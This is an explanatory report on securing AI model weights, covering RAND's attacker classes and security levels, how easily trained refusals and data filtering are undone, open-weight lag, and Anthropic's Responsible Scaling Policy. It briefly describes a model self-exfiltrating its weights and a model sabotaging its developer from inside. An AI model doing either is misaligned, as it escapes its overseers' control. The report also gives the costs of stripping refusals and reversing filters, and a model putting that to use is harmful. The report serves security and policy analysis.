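# Model weight security and the AI safety commitments that depend on it

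## Model weights, their theft and the five security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, turns text into numbers, combines these with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and turns the result back into text. Training on a huge quantity of text adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Almost everything the model can do depends on its weights, so anyone with a copy of them and enough computers can run the model.

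Most developers of leading models keep the weights on servers they own or rent, and customers send in questions and get answers back. In a 2023 statement that appears in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, OpenAI said it keeps control of the weights of its most capable models by giving outsiders access through an API (a connection that lets other programs use the model).

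Much of AI safety now depends on that arrangement. Developers filter inputs and outputs, ban accounts, and train models to refuse dangerous requests. They release some models only to selected users, and some developers have promised to pause training or release under stated conditions. A safety framework, the published plan in which a developer ties dangerous capabilities to protective measures, usually combines several such promises, and most of them assume that the developer alone decides who runs the model. Their value therefore depends on which thieves developers can keep out, and on how much of each promise still holds if someone else has a copy.

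### What a copy costs and what it is worth

The size of a model is the number of its weights times the storage each one takes. A trillion weights at one byte each take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and many developers compress them further. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot published in July 2026, is a useful example because anyone can download and measure it. It is also a fair stand-in for closed models, which outsiders can't measure, because it scored close to the leading ones of that summer on many of the tests in *Kimi K3*, its page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The chip maker AMD (2026) found 2.78 trillion weights in a file of 1.56 terabytes, or roughly four and a half bits per weight. Copying that file over a one-gigabit connection takes about three and a half hours.

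Training a model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, about four for every three words). At that price, GPT-4's training bill would buy about 15 trillion tokens of output. These prices are old, but the gap between them makes weights worth stealing, because a thief pays only to run the model and skips the data collection, experiments and months of computing.

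The thief still needs machines. AMD ran Kimi K3 on a single server with eight of its chips, where the weights took up about two-thirds of each chip's memory, but this was a check that the model works, not a service for thousands of users. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's post on Hugging Face, describes running the model on sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have less memory, across two servers. One of the two serving programs the user tried failed on a memory bug. The hosting company Northflank lists what an operator needs besides the weights: configuration files, the tokenizer files that fix how the model cuts up text, and serving software that supports the model's architecture. Moonshot made its model for others to download, but someone who steals from a closed developer has to take these parts too or work them out, which takes engineers. This is probably not much of an obstacle.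 Nevo and colleagues think a thief might infer the architecture from the structure of the weights. They also consider the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since it is a small piece of information that many employees need to know.

A thief who steals only the weights still lacks the training data, the training code and the people who know how to use them, which the thief would need to make the next model, though the weights can reveal some of the training methods. The thief can fine-tune the stolen model (train it a little further for a purpose), but it will still become outdated, and the thief would have to steal the developer's next model separately.

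The large size of the weights also helps the defender. If the hardware around them lets out only ten megabits per second, a copy that would otherwise take an afternoon takes two weeks, which gives the developer time to notice. The experts whom Nevo and colleagues consulted disagreed sharply about this idea. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and would barely hinder legitimate use, while others thought they were ineffective and would harm it.

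### The ways to lose a model

In the simplest case, an outsider with no legitimate access breaks in and copies the weights out, which security specialists call exfiltration. The break-in may be digital, physical or through a supplier. In insider theft, an employee or contractor misuses access that the developer granted, for private reasons or for someone else. The two cases can be hard to tell apart in practice, because an outsider using an engineer's stolen login looks like that engineer to the system, and because governments recruit insiders.

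Weights can also leak through accident or carelessness. By 2024, this had happened to at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time. Nevo and colleagues point to a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. These leaks are permanent because no one can recall the copies once they are circulating.

A newer worry is that a model might copy its own weights to a machine the developer does not control. Developers now run models as agents that write code and operate computers inside their own networks, so a model with enough permissions could do this from a position much like an insider's. RAND's analysis does not really cover this case, because it measures attackers by their staff, time and money and assumes they are human.

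Someone may also use a model without permission and without copying it, for example through a stolen account or from inside the developer's network. This can do serious harm, but the model still runs on the developer's machines. The developer can close the account, fix the vulnerability and read the logs, none of which it can do for a copy on someone else's server.

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs, which passes on some of the other model's abilities without a break-in. An ordinary customer can attempt it. Model extraction, which is more ambitious, means reconstructing the weights themselves from the model's answers. Nevo and colleagues estimated that anyone short of a state has at most a 20 percent chance of succeeding at extraction, but they said both techniques were likely to change fast.

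Attackers can also steal algorithmic insights, the knowledge of how to train and run a strong model. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's follow-up on this subject, note that between 2012 and 2023 better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Stealing such insights can therefore give a thief years of progress. They are also far harder to guard than weights. Weights are a huge file that can be kept in one place, whereas an insight may be in code, in a slide deck and in several people's heads, and some of the most important ones are short enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The experts in that study worried most about human contact, including employees who accidentally reveal something at a conference.

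Stolen weights and stolen insights are useful to different thieves. Weights provide a capability that works immediately, even for a buyer with no research staff. An insight helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to act on it, but it improves every later model they build. A government with its own AI industry might reasonably prefer the insight, while a criminal group can do little with one except sell it. Securing the weights does little to protect insights, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define a separate set of security levels for them.

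### RAND's five classes of attacker

Developers often say they protect their weights, but this means little unless they specify which attackers they protect them against. The 2024 RAND report was meant to give developers and governments a common vocabulary for specifying this. Nevo and colleagues interviewed 32 people: fourteen senior staff of leading AI companies (eight of them in security), six government specialists in national security, six security experts from industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two specialists in insider threats.

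The RAND report "Securing AI Model Weights" sorts attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, according to the resources the attacker can put into a single operation. It also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection needed against the class with the same number.

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget | Level needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
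| OC1 | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
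| OC4 | Ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical entry, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, some years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

Besides larger budgets, OC4 and OC5 attackers have state resources that criminals cannot buy, such as legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. OC3 includes attackers as different as a disgruntled researcher and a crime syndicate. Nevo and colleagues put them together because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap.

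The figures also date from 2024 and are based on human labour. If AI tools can find software flaws with little effort, a small group can mount an operation that once took a large one, and the same defences will stop fewer attackers.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

The researchers then listed the routes, or attack vectors, that an attacker could use to steal weights. They included a route if they found evidence that it had worked in a real attack on some digital system, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for real cases that were not public. The list has 38 routes in nine families. The experts then scored each route for each class of attacker, from 1 (at most a 20 percent chance of success) to 5 (more than 80 percent). The last two columns count the routes in each family that got a 5.

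| Family | Routes | Examples | Scored 5 for OC4 | Scored 5 for OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, including ones unknown to the vendor | 2 | 4 |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords | 3 | 3 |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Backdoors in security products | 0 | 0 |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | A less protected copy of the weights | 1 | 1 |
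| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software, extraction, distillation | 1 | 2 |
| Difficult access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from hardware | 0 | 1 |
| Physical access | 7 | Planted devices, armed break-in | 0 | 2 |
| Supply chain | 3 | Compromised equipment or code from suppliers | 2 | 2 |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, placing a job candidate | 0 | 5 |

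An ordinary state operation gets the top score on nine routes, and a top-priority state operation gets it on twenty. Crime syndicates and insiders get the top score on two routes: deceiving staff and expanding access they already have.

It is easy to read too much into these scores, because they describe one operation against an average technology company with only basic, SL1-type protection, and "success" means a real step towards the weights, after which other obstacles may remain. They are also rough averages of expert opinion, and the experts disagreed most about state attackers. Nevo and colleagues, however, give several reasons to think the scores are too low. Many of the national security experts they interviewed said that the vast majority of the top state operations they knew of had never become public, so a count of known attacks will miss much of what states can do. The analysis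 also mostly assumes that the attacking government is foreign. Weights are much harder to protect if the developer's own government is willing to act against it at home.

Nine of the routes score 1 for every class up to OC3 and higher for at least one class of state attacker. (The number is eight in the report's text and about a dozen in its summary.) The nine include picking up signals that hardware leaks, getting past guards and locks, and placing an agent on the staff. A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against these, and strength elsewhere does not make up for it, since good encryption hardly matters if an attacker can bribe an engineer.

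### What each level asks for

Each level builds on the one before. SL1 means using modern commercial products and cloud services properly. At SL2, the developer keeps the weights only on servers, logs sensitive access and tracks copies. SL2 is not meant to protect against insiders, although RAND (2024) calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

At security level 3 (SL3), staff work with the weights through software that makes copying difficult, access requires strict controls such as approval by more than one person, and the weights have two independent layers of security in case one fails. SL4 requires four layers, and at critical points the developer no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave, and confidential computing protects the weights even while the chips are working with them. The developer also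 vets its investors.

SL5 calls for eight layers of security, supervision of everyone's access, and protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive secrets. The weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world, except where they are used to serve users.

RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, and the listed measures are estimates of the minimum needed to do so. A developer could in principle get the same protection by other means, and one that implements every SL3 measure may still not stop an OC3 attacker. RAND did not offer the framework as a standard that companies could certify themselves against, so when a company mentions a level, it is worth checking whether it means that it has implemented the measures or that it can stop the attacker.

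### Ordinary and top-priority state operations

SL4 and SL5 differ in how badly the attacking government wants the weights, and the same government can be behind both kinds of attack. The most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers the handful that matter most to them, with ten times the staff and a hundred times the budget. The experts gave placing a candidate in the company a 40 to 60 percent chance of working in an OC4 operation and over 80 percent in an OC5 operation. They put the chance of reaching into a network with no internet connection at 20 to 40 percent for OC4 and 60 to 80 percent for OC5.

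A developer's security can therefore become inadequate even if the developer changes nothing. Defences that were adequate when its model was one intelligence target among many are no longer adequate once a government decides that it must have that model. In 2023 Nevo told VentureBeat that models could plausibly become significant for national security within two years. A true claim to have reached SL4 means that a developer can withstand most ordinary state operations, but not necessarily a theft that a state has made a priority.

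SL5 is defined more cautiously than the lower levels. Systems at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" stop their attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. In 2024 RAND said that reaching SL5 was not possible at the time. Doing so would probably require help from the national security community, and the measures might take about five years to develop and put in place. A standard for SL5 followed in 2026. RAND wanted some research to start early, including work on isolated networks for training and research, and on hardware that would let a model answer questions without exposing its weights.

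RAND judged that nobody could at the time protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers, and commercial models have to interact with the internet. In the talk *The AI Security Landscape*, Dan Lahav, one of the report's authors, contrasted AI companies with a nuclear weapons programme. A state can build its centrifuges in an isolated place, whereas AI companies are essentially startups that want the whole world to be able to use what they make.

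The experts broadly agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require and disagreed only modestly about SL3, but not all of them shared RAND's view of the higher levels. Opinions there ranged from thinking the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker to thinking no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer's claim that it can stop criminals is therefore reasonably well supported if it has implemented the necessary measures, but the experts had not settled whether a developer can stop states.

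## Which safeguards survive a theft

A thief who copies a model's weights also gets the safeguards trained into them, but not those that depend on the developer's programs and staff. Researchers can rarely examine a stolen model, so most of the evidence about which safeguards survive a theft comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. Someone who downloads one is in much the same technical position as a thief, with full access to the weights and nobody watching.

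### Filters, monitoring, bans and withdrawal

A developer uses several safeguards on a model it hosts. A filter, often a smaller AI model, checks each question and can block it, and another checks the answer before the customer sees it. Monitoring systems look for suspicious patterns across many conversations, and staff ban accounts. If someone finds a way past the filters, the developer can improve them for every user at once. If the model proves too dangerous, the developer can withdraw it.

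A stolen copy has none of the safeguards that the developer operates. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, points out that people who run a model on their own machines can leave out the filters. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models, lists monitoring, filters and user bans among the measures that work only while the developer controls access, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The developer also loses the power to withdraw the model, and staged access fails because the thief is a user the developer never selected.

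The loss is greatest for abilities with both good and bad uses, such as hacking. A security engineer and a criminal may ask a model to look for the same flaw in the same software, so a model that always refused couldn't help the engineer. A developer can instead look at who is asking, what else they have asked and whether the pattern looks like an attack, but only while the requests pass through its servers.

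A thief also has more time to find a model's weaknesses. A customer who keeps probing a hosted model risks a ban, but a thief can probe a private copy for months. Rescorla adds that attack methods improve, so a model that seemed safe when its weights got out may not stay safe. Any fixes the developer later makes to the original won't reach the stolen copy.

### Trained refusals

After the main round of training, developers train a model further on examples of how it should behave, which teaches it to decline dangerous requests. This behavior is stored in the weights, so a thief who steals them gets it too. If the thief changed nothing, the stolen model would still refuse many of the requests the original refuses.

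A fairly small amount of extra training produces refusals, and a small amount more can remove them. According to Rescorla, current models lose very little of their ability in the process, and versions of popular open-weight models without refusals already circulate widely.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested how general the problem is. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each of 21 open-weight models, searching for the settings that did the most damage. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its earlier score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. In its worst case, every model scored above 0.74, including five versions of one Llama model that researchers had hardened against this sort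 of tampering.

Without the condition about general ability, some models scored as very harmful even though they had lost much of the competence that would make them useful to anyone. Even with it, the score measures a model's willingness to answer more than how much its answers would help someone do harm. The 21 models were also small, with at most eight billion weights. Hossain and colleagues ran further tests on models of up to 70 billion, but Kimi K3 has about forty times as many. Retraining a larger model takes more hardware, but a thief who can run one can probably find enough, because little retraining is needed.

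Claims that a new defence has solved the problem have not held up well so far. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of defences often reported resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training (a step is one small update of the weights). When other researchers tested the defences, the best resisted several hundred steps.

Refusals may also do little even when no one has tampered with them. AISI reports that safeguards hardly interfered when it tested the hacking abilities of recent open-weight models. Trained refusals would probably delay a thief with one competent engineer by only days.

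### Data filtering

Developers can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. A thief can easily train a stolen model to stop refusing requests, but further training cannot bring out knowledge the model does not have. This makes data filtering the most promising safeguard against misuse of a stolen model, at least in principle.

In the main experiment, reported in *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text about biology relevant to weapons. They used a list of key terms to flag suspicious documents, and in one version a small AI model then checked some of these to keep the harmless ones. The stricter version removed about 8 to 9 percent of documents. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing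 power as training, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of hostile training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

Filtering appears to become more effective as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered models knew roughly as much medicine as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

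These results are weaker than they sound, because the price of undoing a filter depends on the cost of computing, not the number of training steps. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed virus proteins from the training data of models that learn patterns in proteins much as language models learn patterns in text. The models became worse at tasks involving viruses but stayed about as good at everything else, and the effect was again greater in larger models. Further training on the missing proteins then restored the lost performance, using only about $80 of computing even for the largest model, which has three billion weights. They estimate that undoing the filter in the *Deep Ignorance* models would cost less than $100.

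In the protein study, the cost of restoring a filtered ability rose at least in proportion to the model's size. Kimi K3 has about a thousand times as many weights as the largest model in that study, so doing so in a model of its size might cost tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. This estimate extrapolates crudely from one kind of model to another, but it is within the $1 million budget that RAND assumes for a crime syndicate and is a tiny fraction of the cost of training.

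The $100 estimate assumes that the thief already has suitable missing material and knows how to train a model on it. Neither requirement is much of an obstacle for a government laboratory, but collecting the material may be the whole difficulty for an amateur, since someone who could do that would have less need of the model's help. There is also a cheaper method than training. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone includes it in the prompt or gives the model a search tool, and none of the defences they tested withstood this in combination with further training.

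### The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot, a leading developer, tried filtering on a large model in October 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. It had planned from the start to publish the model's weights. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws kept rising with further training, although nobody had tried to teach it hacking. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general data and to security tasks in the later training, where the model learns by trial and error. It removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

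The company then compared the released model with a version that had skipped the cuts. Each had three attempts per task to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released one 81 percent, so the cuts doubled the failure rate. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent, so the new model is far better at hacking than the old one despite the cuts.

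In a statement quoted in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, which is a narrower goal than making the model harmless. The cut in hacking ability may have been enough to meet that goal, because Constantin reports that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model, scored 85.7 percent on the same test, and Moonshot ranks its own model behind the best closed ones.

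Two likely reasons explain why filtering achieved less here than in the biology experiments. Hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, whereas knowledge about particular viruses is easier to separate from the rest of biology. The filtering also came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so it presumably retained what K3 had learned about security in its original training.

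A closed developer also has reason to filter lightly because its customers include security firms and biologists who pay for the abilities that filtering would remove. Maiwald and colleagues mention a technique that might help. During training, the developer confines the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the weights, which it can then remove to get a second model without that knowledge. Trusted users get the full version, and everyone else gets the reduced one. A thief who can reach both will take the full version, so the technique helps against theft only if the developer guards that version much more closely.

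### A state, a criminal group and a public leak

The safeguards on the original model stay in place after a theft. Ordinary customers face the same filters and the same risk of a ban, and a malicious person without access to the stolen copy gains nothing. The damage therefore depends on who has the copy, what they want it for and whether it spreads.

A government that steals a model will want to hide the operation and keep the model from rivals and criminals, since it gains more if they don't have it. The copy may therefore stay in few hands, though the government's own security could fail. Trained refusals and data filtering would not hinder a government much, because it has engineers to retrain the model and specialists to supply the knowledge that filtering removed. It already has hackers and weapons scientists, so the model would mostly make existing programmes faster and cheaper. It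 might also use the copy to speed up its own AI research, which would weaken any promise by the original developer to pause.

Criminals mostly want money, so they would use a stolen model for fraud and for breaking into companies, or they would sell it. Selling the file is a poor way to make money, because the first buyer can resell it. A group might instead sell access through a hosted service much like the original but without the safeguards. That requires servers, staff and a way of finding customers, all of which the police could look for. Data filtering could in theory limit what such a group can do, but the group would most want the model for hacking, where filtering has achieved least so far.

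If a thief publishes the weights, far more people could use them, and nobody can reverse the release. Once one person removes the refusals and posts the result, everyone else can download that version. The users would include people who lack the skill to steal or retrain a model. A few of them would want to cause mass harm, and no government or profit-seeking gang would choose to help them. Cost would still keep many of these users out, since a model as large as Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware. Data filtering helps most in this case, because many of them would have neither the material that was filtered out nor the skill to train a model on it.

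### Expected harm

A simple formula shows how much security matters compared with the other safeguards:

expected harm = P(no theft) × harm with safeguards + P(theft) × harm after theft

P(theft) is the probability that someone steals the model during its useful life. "Harm with safeguards" is the harm users cause despite the filters, refusals and bans if nobody steals the model, and "harm after theft" is all the harm that occurs if someone does.

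The figures in this example are invented. Suppose P(theft) is 0.2, and harm is 1 unit with safeguards and 6 units after theft. Expected harm is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 6 = 2.0, and theft accounts for 1.2 of it, although it happens only one time in five. Now suppose the developer can make only one improvement. Halving the harm that gets past the safeguards lowers expected harm to 0.8 × 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.6. Halving P(theft) instead lowers it to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.5, which is slightly better.

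The ranking depends on the inputs. In each row of the table, the last two columns give the total after one improvement.

| P(theft) | Harm with safeguards | Harm after theft | Total | Halve harm with safeguards | Halve P(theft) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 6 | 1.25 | 0.78 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.25 | 2.25 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 20 | 4.8 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
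| 0.2 | 3 | 6 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 |

Halving the probability of theft is a better choice than improving the filters when that probability multiplied by the harm after theft is larger than the harm with safeguards. If the harm is 1 with safeguards and 6 after theft, this is true when the probability of theft is above one in six. Improving the filters is better if theft is unlikely, if a stolen copy adds little harm, or if a lot of harm already gets past the safeguards.

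A small change in the assumptions makes the first row a tie. The calculation assumes that better safeguards leave harm after theft at 6. But the developer's own customers keep using the original model after a theft, and if they account for 1 of those 6 units, better safeguards also cut their share to 0.5. Harm after theft then falls to 5.5 and the total to 1.5, the same total as halving P(theft) gives.

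A third option is to reduce the harm a stolen copy can do, which is the aim of data filtering. Halving that harm from 6 to 3 gives 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, which is better than either of the other options. The Kimi result does not suggest that filtering can yet halve the harm from a stolen model that is good at hacking. Filtering might come closer for biology, at least against people without expertise.

The single figure for harm after theft also averages over thieves who would do different amounts of harm. Suppose the probability of 0.2 consists of 0.15 for a state that keeps the copy secret, with a harm of 3, and 0.05 for a public leak, with a harm of 15. These contribute 0.45 and 0.75 to the expected harm, which again totals 1.2. The leak accounts for a quarter of the probability of theft but more than 60 percent of the expected harm, so a developer with these numbers should worry more about leaks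 than their probability alone suggests. Someone who thinks a hostile government with a secret copy is the greater danger can swap the two harm figures and get the opposite result.

Nobody knows the formula's real inputs, and they are not independent. A more capable model does more harm after a theft and attracts more skilled thieves, so both figures in the second half of the formula tend to rise together. The formula also leaves out how much time and effort each improvement takes. Halving the risk of theft by a state could take years of work on new hardware, while a better filter might take a few months.

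### Does theft matter if open-weight models are nearly as good?

An obvious objection is that a stolen model adds little to the danger if attackers can download open-weight models that are almost as capable as closed ones and have few effective safeguards. Rescorla comes close to this view, expecting that well-funded attackers will have AI whatever closed developers do. At worst, Rescorla expects, they will have to run open-weight models on their own computers and accept slightly weaker results.

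Open-weight models can already do damage without anyone stealing a model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an October 2026 study in which one of them, GLM 5.3, studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. It turned them into working attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A stolen model adds to this danger only to the extent that it is more capable than the best model available for download, and only until open-weight models catch up.

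Open-weight models catch up with closed ones on general ability within months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the time since a publicly available closed model first reached the score of today's best open-weight model. On 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leader, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo, the best American model. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and Kimi's was only 64 days when its weights came out in early November. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its own capability index, where the gap was about as large as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) puts the lag at 4.4 months, measured by the length of the tasks that models can finish.

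Some of these figures may make the open-weight models look more capable than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private questions. One possible explanation is that developers, deliberately or not, train their models towards the tests they can see.

Open-weight models lag somewhat further behind in hacking. In July 2026 AISI put the lag at four months on short tasks that each test one skill, and at nearly seven on simulated attacks against whole company networks, though it treats the second figure as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests. In 2025 it had measured six to ten months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an Epoch AI index instead and finds a lag at the upper end of AISI's 2026 range, with GLM-5.3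 as the best open-weight model.

An average lag understates the gap between downloadable and closed models on the hardest kinds of hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests that AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran in the summer of 2026. One set of 41 tasks involved flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The highest level of success was to make the browser run any code the attacker chose. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 never reached that level, while the best comparison models did so on 20 of the 41 tasks on average. The evaluators had switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards for the test, which is roughly how a thief would have them. On these tasks, a stolen model would have given an attacker abilities that no downloadable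 model could at the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro is much better at exploiting flaws than Kimi K3, but Moonshot measured that on a different test, so it is hard to say how much of this gap remains.

Stealing a model on the day of its release therefore adds danger for about three or four months in general ability and roughly four to seven months in hacking. Stealing it two months later shortens each period by two months, and stealing it before release extends each period by the time left until release. Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score privately well before the public sees it, so measured lags probably understate the advantage of stealing an unreleased model. A thief who stays inside the developer's network and copies each new model could keep the lead indefinitely.

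None of these measurements cover biological or chemical weapons, and AISI warns against generalizing from its hacking results to other abilities. Open-weight models could lag further behind closed models on these weapons if their developers filter the data, as Moonshot did for hacking. If filtering keeps an ability out of open-weight models, a thief can get it only from a closed model, which makes theft more valuable.

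A lag of a few months can still matter a great deal. AISI describes it as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and repair flaws before attackers have the same abilities without safeguards. A theft shortens or ends that time, and if the thief keeps quiet, the defenders won't know. An open release gives both sides the model on the same day. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that the systems that stop one attack can then stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic of releasing dangerous abilities openly, replies that hospitals can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. Even if Delangue is right about open releases, his argument does not apply to a secret theft, because the defenders don't get the model.

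The objection applies to a closed developer's filters and refusals as well as to weight security. If attackers can do something just as well with a model they download, neither protection prevents it, and both are worth less. Both still matter for abilities that only closed models have, and for those abilities the filters and refusals work only as long as nobody else has the weights.

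## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. Early versions committed Anthropic to reaching a stated standard of security before it trained or released a dangerous model. Since February 2026 the policy has committed Anthropic to less, but it recommends that every leading developer protect its most capable models against states.

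### The promise of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarizes the company's 2023 commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. The commitment covered model theft as well as misuse by customers, so Anthropic would have to pause if its filters were ready but its security was not.

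The policy grouped its measures into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). From version 2.0 (October 2024), each level was a set of safeguards, and Anthropic had to move to a higher level when a model reached a capability threshold. For example, a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons required ASL-3. That level has a Deployment Standard, which covers measures such as filters and monitoring, and a Security Standard, which covers protection against theft of the weights.

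In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists the controls it was planning in October 2024 for the ASL-3 Security Standard. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, and only after giving a reason, getting a colleague's approval and confirming the request with a hardware key. Researchers would use tools that did not expose the weights directly. Staff computers would run only approved software, and the company would plant fake model weights on its network to catch intruders. Much of this resembles RAND's list for SL3, although Anthropic called its list non-binding.

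Version 2.0 was also looser than its predecessor in some ways. Anthropic dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, because those models had not reached a dangerous threshold, and it replaced detailed requirements for ASL-3 with a general outcome. Committing to an outcome lets a company replace a poor control with a better one without rewriting its policy, but outsiders find an outcome harder to check than a list of requirements.

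### Version 2.2 and insiders

The intended outcome for ASL-3 was to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", so the strength of the standard depends on which attackers Anthropic excluded. At first, the only insiders it expressly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May 2025, in version 2.2, it excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. A "sophisticated" insider here is one who has, or can request, access to the systems that process the weights. The standard therefore excluded the employees best placed to steal a model, and still covered insiders without such access unless a state had compromised them.

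Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. Critics objected that the company had relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. A promise is worth less if the company that made it can narrow it a week before it applies, though the timing doesn't show that Anthropic would have failed to meet the original standard.

Anthropic gives its reasons in the changelog at the end of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For weapons, it worried about many people getting access to a model without safeguards. It thought a universal jailbreak (a technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to cause this than theft, and few employees could steal the weights anyway. ASL-3 also applied to models that could do the work of junior AI researchers. For those models, Anthropic worried mainly about sabotage from inside by the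 model itself, which generally doesn't require anyone to steal the weights.

The argument about jailbreaks is weaker than it looks, because the company can fix a jailbreak but cannot recall weights that an insider has posted online. Few employees may be able to post them, but a single leak would give an unguarded model to everyone with the hardware to run it.

Critics and staff have also disagreed about who counts as an insider. Anthropic runs its models partly on other companies' servers, and one critic asked what would stop a senior manager at such a company from taking a copy. The critic took "insiders" to mean only Anthropic's own employees. On that reading, ASL-3 should stop this manager, because it covers corporate espionage. Staff who replied in a personal capacity disagreed about what ASL-3 covers, which makes it hard to hold the company to the standard. One said the May change put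 the case out of scope. Another considered a partner's employees in scope if they could reach the machines but had no authorised access to the weights, and was confident that Anthropic was well protected against them.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the whole structure. It described a collective action problem: the danger to society depends on what all developers do, so if a careful developer stops while others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

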